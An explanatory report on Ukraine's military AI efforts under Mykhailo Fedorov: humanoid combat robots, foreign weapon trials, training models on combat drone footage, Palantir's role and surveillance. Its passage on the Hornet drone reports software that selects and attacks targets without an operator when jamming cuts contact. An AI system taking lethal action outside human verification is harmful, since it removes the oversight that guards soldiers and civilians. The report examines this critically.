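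Another complaint comes from Gonzalez (2026), who warned in *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* that the venture could anger Ukraine's European supporters because it would probably share defense expertise with American firms instead. Fedorov's unpaid work for Italy's defense minister and his company's wish to sell to EU countries suggest that he does not intend to exclude Europe. He said in his September press release that "Ukraine will be the priority for me", but this does not address his financial interest.

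### The Army of Robots

On 26 September 2026, at the IT Arena conference in Lviv, Fedorov launched the Army of Robots. Its name and method come from the Army of Drones. He again wants to invest in private firms, start projects of his own, test the results with soldiers and quickly expand production of whatever works. He set a deadline of six months, or late March 2027, for a humanoid robot to strike its first Russian soldier, and a deadline of one year for robots and drones to take a Russian position with no infantry in the assault.

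Humanoid robots would begin with simple jobs such as reloading a machine gun, changing a battery or installing a sensor. Later, they and other ground robots would lay and clear mines, carry supplies, scout and bring back the wounded. Humanlike hands are useful for the first jobs because the equipment is designed for people to handle. Humanoids make less sense for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, which Ukrainian units already do with wheeled and tracked robots. These cost less to build than a two-legged robot and are less likely to fall over in mud.

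Fedorov is aiming for a price of $10,000–20,000 per robot and thinks Ukraine needs tens of thousands, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*. Twenty thousand would cost $200–400 million, which is affordable compared with what Ukraine already spends on drones. The price is plausible, since the Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid for $16,000 in 2024. But that machine can lift only a few kilograms, and Unitree did not build it for shellfire, jamming or a Ukrainian winter.

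The six-month deadline looks very tight. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) quotes the head of a firm testing humanoids in Ukraine as giving 2027 as the earliest date. He sells such robots and so has reason to be optimistic, but even if he is right, Fedorov would have only the first three months of that year. A single staged strike could meet the first target without showing that the robots are useful. The second is a better test because taking a trench requires many machines to work together while the enemy tries to stop them.

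Analysts at InformNapalm, a volunteer intelligence group, pointed out that people have to charge, repair, program and arm the robots, and recover them when they break down. The group proposed counting how many hours of human work in the danger zone the robots replace, and how many people in the rear it takes to support them. This is a better measure than either of Fedorov's, because an army short of soldiers gains less if every robot at the front needs several technicians behind it. The group also warned that more robots would give hackers more targets, while a bill to create Ukrainian cyber forces had been waiting for its second reading since October 2025.

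Critics have long accused Fedorov of putting on presentations with little behind them, and the Army of Robots gave them new grounds. His launch video showed humanoids evacuating the wounded and clearing mines, which were only proposed uses. Lunden, writing before the launch, thought Fedorov's marketing background had taught him that showing can matter more than doing. In Lviv, Fedorov responded by pointing to the success of the Army of Drones. That comparison helps him only up to a point, because he still needs a humanoid that works. In 2022, working drones were already sold in shops and soldiers had used them in combat, so his task was to get more. On the day of the launch, his team was still recruiting engineers, and the only new weapon Yelizarov showed in November was a flying one.

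## Ukraine as a testing ground for military AI

Fedorov's plan to try out robots with soldiers resembles an offer he made to foreign companies while he was in government. In autumn 2023 he told TIME, "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab," and called the country "the best test ground for all the newest tech" (Bergengruen, 2024, *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*). In a July 2025 video message to LANDEURO, a military conference in Wiesbaden, Germany, he said, "Every innovation is tested directly in real combat conditions." His adviser Giorgi Tskhakaia said in the same session, "Let's test everything in Ukraine" (Whitaker, 2025, *Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to LANDEURO audience*). In May 2026, after meeting Palantir's Alex Karp, Fedorov called the sharing of combat data "the next step in developing win-win cooperation", according to The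 Insider's *General AI*.

TIME used the phrase "AI war lab", which is not Fedorov's own, as a headline in February 2024, and the German broadcaster DW reused it in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026). "Testing ground" was also in wide use by then, including in *Ukraine's battle-tested tech* (2024) in The Ploughshares Monitor, published by a Canadian peace group. Fedorov's own phrases describe a service that Ukraine provides on its own terms, while "war lab" does not specify who runs the experiment. In 2022 the companies often ran it, because officials took whatever help they could get. By late 2023 Ukraine had become choosier, and a senior Palantir executive told Bergengruen that the message was now "you're lucky to be here." Ukraine has continued to make the offer since Fedorov left office. In September 2026 Digital Minister Oksana Ferchuk invited Europe to use Ukraine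 as an "AI sandbox", the phrase in the headline of Euronews' *Kyiv's digital minister* (2026).

### Trials for foreign weapons

Brave1 announced the Test in Ukraine program on 17 July 2025. Foreign companies and allied governments can submit drones, ground robots, naval drones, jammers, missiles, lasers and AI products. Applicants send in prices and technical specifications. The Defense Post reported that there was no deadline.

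A company then chooses who operates the product. According to Arab News' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025), it can send its own staff to work alongside Ukrainian troops, or ship the product, train Ukrainian crews online and wait for their report. The crews' report covers how the product performed, what the soldiers thought of it and what the maker should change. Brave1 also helps with import rules, data protection and damaged or destroyed equipment, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Artem Moroz, Brave1's head of investor relations, would not say what, if anything, companies pay.

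Ukraine also benefits from the trials. Moroz said they showed the army what technology was available, and Brave1 drew up a list of what it most wanted to see. Air defense was near the top, including interceptor drones and anything that could stop gliding bombs.

About 45 foreign firms had applied to test weapons in Ukraine by 12 August 2025, according to Defense Mirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said the program appealed to companies because they did not have to wait months for permits. The figure counts applications, not trials, and a trial may not involve combat. The first company to take part, the German manufacturer Diehl, tested a ground robot on the Third Assault Brigade's training ground. Soldiers who had used such robots in the war evaluated it, but not under enemy fire. Starting on a range is sensible because an untried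 machine can get its users killed, but it means that "tested in Ukraine" can describe a product that has never been used in combat. The label has commercial value. Deborah Fairlamb, an investor in Ukrainian start-ups, told TIME that at one European defense conference nobody would look at a product without it.

### Training on combat footage

On 12 March 2026 Fedorov, by then defense minister, announced that the military would open millions of drone videos and other records to Ukrainian companies and allied countries. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that partners may train AI models on this battlefield data but may not take the videos away. In return, Ukraine receives the models they train.

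To train a model that lets a drone recognize tanks, people first label the tanks in many images. The model predicts what each image shows, and training software compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can recognize tanks in images it has never seen. Combat footage is valuable because it shows vehicles as drones encounter them, half-hidden and often moving to escape. Under the Ukrainian arrangement, companies train their models on a platform that the ministry controls, without direct access to the sensitive material.

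Ritters put the archive of footage at more than two million hours, or 228 years, growing by over five terabytes a day. Sources differ on how much of it people have labeled. The Caspian Post's *Enter the Killer Robots*, a repost of a New York Times interview from May 2026, reports that Fedorov's library holds more than five million annotated videos. The Insider reports about five million annotated frames, which would be far less, since a frame is a single still image. If The Insider is right, people have labeled an average of two or three frames for each hour of footage.

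The ministry offers this material through Avengers Labs, a platform that draws mostly on Delta, the army's digital map and command system. About 20 companies had expressed interest by May, and in August the ministry said Ukrainian defense firms had received access. Fedorov's aides told The New York Times that the technology was mostly for identifying equipment, not soldiers. But The Insider reports that the labeled targets include individual infantrymen, and some footage shows people running or hiding as drones close in. The data could therefore be used to train drones to target people, even if companies now use it for other purposes.

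The Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine built with Palantir, has a narrower purpose. Ukrainian developers use it mainly to train models that detect and intercept aerial targets, such as Russian attack drones. In May 2026, Fedorov said more than 100 companies were training over 80 models there. That is stronger evidence of demand than the 20 expressions of interest in Avengers Labs, though models in training may never be used on drones.

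In March 2026 the ministry also opened the Defense AI Center, known as A1, under Danylo Tsvok, the government's former chief AI officer. Its staff analyze combat data, forecast enemy actions, and develop autonomous systems and command tools. Britain's defense ministry helps pay for it, according to the Associated Press's *The AP Interview*. Tsvok thinks tightly linked weapons and software could secure the front within three to five years.

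Analysts disagree about how much of this depended on Fedorov. An expert at the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war, told The Insider that many reforms had enough momentum to continue but that others relied on his contacts and his talent for building teams. The military analyst Kirill Mikhailov thinks the change is irreversible. The opening of Avengers Labs to Ukrainian firms, announced a month after Fedorov's dismissal, fits Mikhailov's view.

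### Palantir and the question of control

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022 and was the first head of a major Western company to meet Zelensky after the invasion. Palantir gave Ukraine its software for free, and by early 2024 more than half a dozen government agencies were using it. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar and reports from people on the ground into one picture, and its AI models suggest which targets to strike and how. Fedorov said in 2026 that Ukraine was working with the company on systems to analyze air attacks, process intelligence and plan strikes deep inside Russia. Civilian ministries use Palantir's software to decide which land to clear of mines first and how to keep schools open.

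Karp has claimed that Palantir is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine," but there is little independent evidence for this, according to *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues. They are more concerned that a company like Palantir, unlike an arms maker that hands over a gun, keeps control of its product because it still owns the software that commanders rely on to make decisions. Its share price depends on looking successful in the war, so its interests may diverge from those of the country it serves.

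Companies also use what they learn in Ukraine to improve their products. The Insider calls Ukraine Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI in modern combat. The head of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, told TIME that Ukrainian engineers had "definitely made our product a lot better." Rita Konaev of Georgetown University asked what would happen when such companies' goals no longer matched those of the United States.

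Delta is the best answer to these worries. Ukrainian volunteers began developing it in 2016, and the Defense Ministry took it over in 2023. Bienvenue and colleagues see it as a way for Ukraine to keep some sovereign control. The rules on battlefield data also help, because the videos stay in Ukrainian hands. Neither replaces Palantir's analysis of satellite images or its part in planning long-range strikes, so Ukraine has limited its dependence on the company but not ended it. Karp's backing for Fedorov's fund is another reason to publish the terms on which Palantir works. His backing doesn't show that the company received special treatment, but the public cannot check whether it did.

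### A weak country's bargaining power

Steckler and Winter-Levy think the data gives Ukraine more leverage than its size suggests. The United States and China dominate the computing power, talent and investment behind the most advanced AI. Other countries have to rent it from foreign suppliers, who can switch it off. Ukraine already rents the Google model behind its state assistant. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that a country can escape this dependence by controlling something the leaders need and can't easily make for themselves. The Dutch company ASML has this kind of leverage because every maker of advanced chips needs its machines. Ukraine's leverage comes from its drone industry and its record of combat.

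The argument depends on how Ukraine shares the data. The videos stay in Ukraine and new ones arrive every day, so a partner who leaves loses the material needed to keep its models current. If Ukraine handed over the videos, a partner could take what it wanted and leave. Ukraine can't credibly threaten to cut off the United States, on which it depends for weapons, and the paper doesn't suggest that it try. It argues that Ukraine can make the United States worse off if it leaves, and that the Americans need the data. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but a senior Navy official said the service was capturing "minuscule percentages" of it.

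The paper acknowledges that combat data loses value as fighting changes, that artificially generated data is improving, and that the United States and Israel have combat records of their own. The United States and its allies are also building up their drone industries, and partners may invest in alternatives if Ukraine sets its terms too high. But the paper argues that American and Israeli data cannot replace data from a conventional war fought with large numbers of drones, because it comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents.

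That reply is convincing while the war lasts. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* cites executives who said that Russian forces, which once took a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, might now need only two or three days. Footage therefore goes out of date quickly, which gives partners good reason to keep coming back for more. But a ceasefire would stop the supply of new combat footage, and partners could keep using the models they had already trained even if they stopped cooperating. Ukraine's bargaining power is therefore real but probably temporary, and it would do best to trade it for lasting benefits such as factories or long-term agreements. British funding for the Defense AI Center looks like the kind of return the theory predicts, although Britain was already a close ally.

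### Test subjects and surveillance

In July 2026 the embassy of the Order of Malta, a Catholic order that does humanitarian work, held a conference in Kyiv on AI in Ukraine's humanitarian crisis. According to *Ukraine Shouldn’t Be AI Testing Ground, Order of Malta Warns* (Makarevych, 2026), the order warned against treating the country as an AI testing ground, and experts said it must not become a playground for unethical experiments. The conference covered health care, mental health services and mine clearance as well as the war, so the people at risk include patients and farmers, who cannot easily refuse an experimental tool when they urgently need help.

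Supporters of this testing can answer that Ukraine chooses the experiments. Brave1 decides what it wants to test, soldiers report on the results, and an unproven interceptor may be better than none when drones are attacking a city. This is a good argument for weapons the army has asked for, but a weaker one when soldiers are ordered to use foreign prototypes. It doesn't apply to civilian services, where the usual protections of consent and independent review are still possible in wartime.

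Surveillance raises a longer-term problem. By early 2024, some 1,500 Ukrainian officials in 18 agencies had access to Clearview's facial recognition and had used it to identify more than 230,000 Russians, as well as Ukrainian collaborators. Officials value it because it can link soldiers to evidence of war crimes. Human rights groups told TIME that unchecked access could lead to mass surveillance, and Clearview has faced accusations of breaking European privacy law. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that people only appreciate the technology in a crisis. His argument supports using it during the war, but also implies that officials should lose access, or at least need a court's permission, once the crisis is over.

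### How autonomous the weapons are

Much of the talk about AI in Ukraine overstates what soldiers use. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who wrote the CSIS study, found that AI mostly supported people's decisions and that much of its use was experimental. In March 2025 she told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that drones could navigate or recognize targets by themselves but that full autonomy was far from deployment. Engineers could already combine those functions in one drone, but the army wouldn't let it attack unsupervised because the software made too many mistakes. In one case it classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, but people noticed in time and nobody was killed.

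Bondar's account needs some updating. In 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten drones had attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no link to an operator. Crews who flew over afterwards found that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His statements are the only evidence that fully autonomous drones have killed soldiers, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He described a single test, which doesn't contradict Bondar on everyday practice.

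The Hornet is the main drone of the Logistics Lockdown campaign. The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article, describes Hornets as attacking without human intervention. The Insider gives a more precise account. The drone's software compares the camera image with stored pictures of equipment and looks for details such as black military license plates, vehicle tracks and the letters V and Z. It ranks the targets, and the operator confirms one. If the drone loses contact, it selects a target and attacks on its own. Russian jamming can therefore shift the decision from the operator to the software mid-flight. This seems to conflict with the Defense Ministry's rules, which forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target.

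Some commanders doubted how much machines could do, and told The New York Times that talk of a rapid move to unmanned battle was out of touch with muddy trenches and broken bodies. In April 2026 a Ukrainian unit called Skala lost four armored vehicles in an assault near Pokrovsk, and Fedorov's adviser Serhii Sternenko said that treating soldiers this way was "a crime." Skala replied that its men had taken a necessary risk to back up their comrades, and invited Sternenko to enlist. The quarrel added to the wider conflict between Fedorov and Syrskyi. But Fedorov also had support in the army. Kyrylo Veres, who commands the K-2 brigade, said the minister was "on one wavelength with us."

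The commanders' doubts are strongest about ground fighting, where mud, ruins and friendly troops confuse both machines and people. Results are better in the air. The Insider reports that the share of Shahed drones Ukraine intercepted rose from 83% to 91% during Fedorov's six months as minister, though more interceptors and better organization may explain much of the increase.

### Survival and the missing rules

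The Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media asked in August 2026 whether ethics was a luxury for a country in Ukraine's position. The argument that it is begins with Russia's advantage in soldiers and money, which means Ukraine loses if both sides lose soldiers at the same rate. Machines can take over some of the most dangerous work, and Zelensky said that ground robots had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months. A drone that can finish its attack without an operator will also hit more often under jamming. Russia is developing the same weapons, so if Ukraine held back, it would suffer the losses without preventing the technology. Delay also means more deaths. As Tsvok told the Associated Press, AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival."

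Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, accepts that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible." Fedorov goes further and treats autonomy as a permanent guarantee of safety, telling The New York Times that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that had them would be protected. The comparison is weak, since nuclear weapons deter attack partly because few countries can build them and a single one can destroy a city. Cheap drones spread quickly, and Russia already has many.

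The survival argument is strong for keeping drones flying under jamming and sending robots instead of people, but it doesn't justify everything that goes on in a testing ground. A foreign company that perfects a weapon in Ukraine can sell it for wars in which nobody's survival is at stake. A country with a just cause must still tell soldiers from civilians, because the laws of war impose that duty on defenders as well as invaders. Tsvok himself denies that Ukraine is aiming for "100% autonomy."

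There is dispute over how to apply those laws when software selects the target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that they govern human decisions and don't cover what happens when a machine acts without one. Many such systems are also black boxes, meaning people cannot see how they reach a result. He counts three civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 among the victims of such weapons. The Ukrainian Nobel Peace Prize laureate Oleksandra Matviichuk called for binding rules on AI that month, according to Kathpress' *Nobelpreisträgerin Matwijtschuk fordert UN-Reform und klare KI-Regeln*, so the demand also comes from a country at war.

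Ukraine has no law on military AI. The digital ministry under Fedorov chose not to regulate it so that developers could respond quickly to needs at the front, and published only a nonbinding white paper. The main safeguard is the Defense Ministry's requirement that a person verify the target. Hoskins calls this a "nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to a system that works faster than they do. He is probably right about decisions made in seconds. But a person did catch the software's mistake about the Ukrainian soldier, so human verification can still catch some errors.

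On 21 November 2026, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). Experts have two years to write the text, so armies will probably keep using weapons like the Hornet without agreed rules until at least late 2028.
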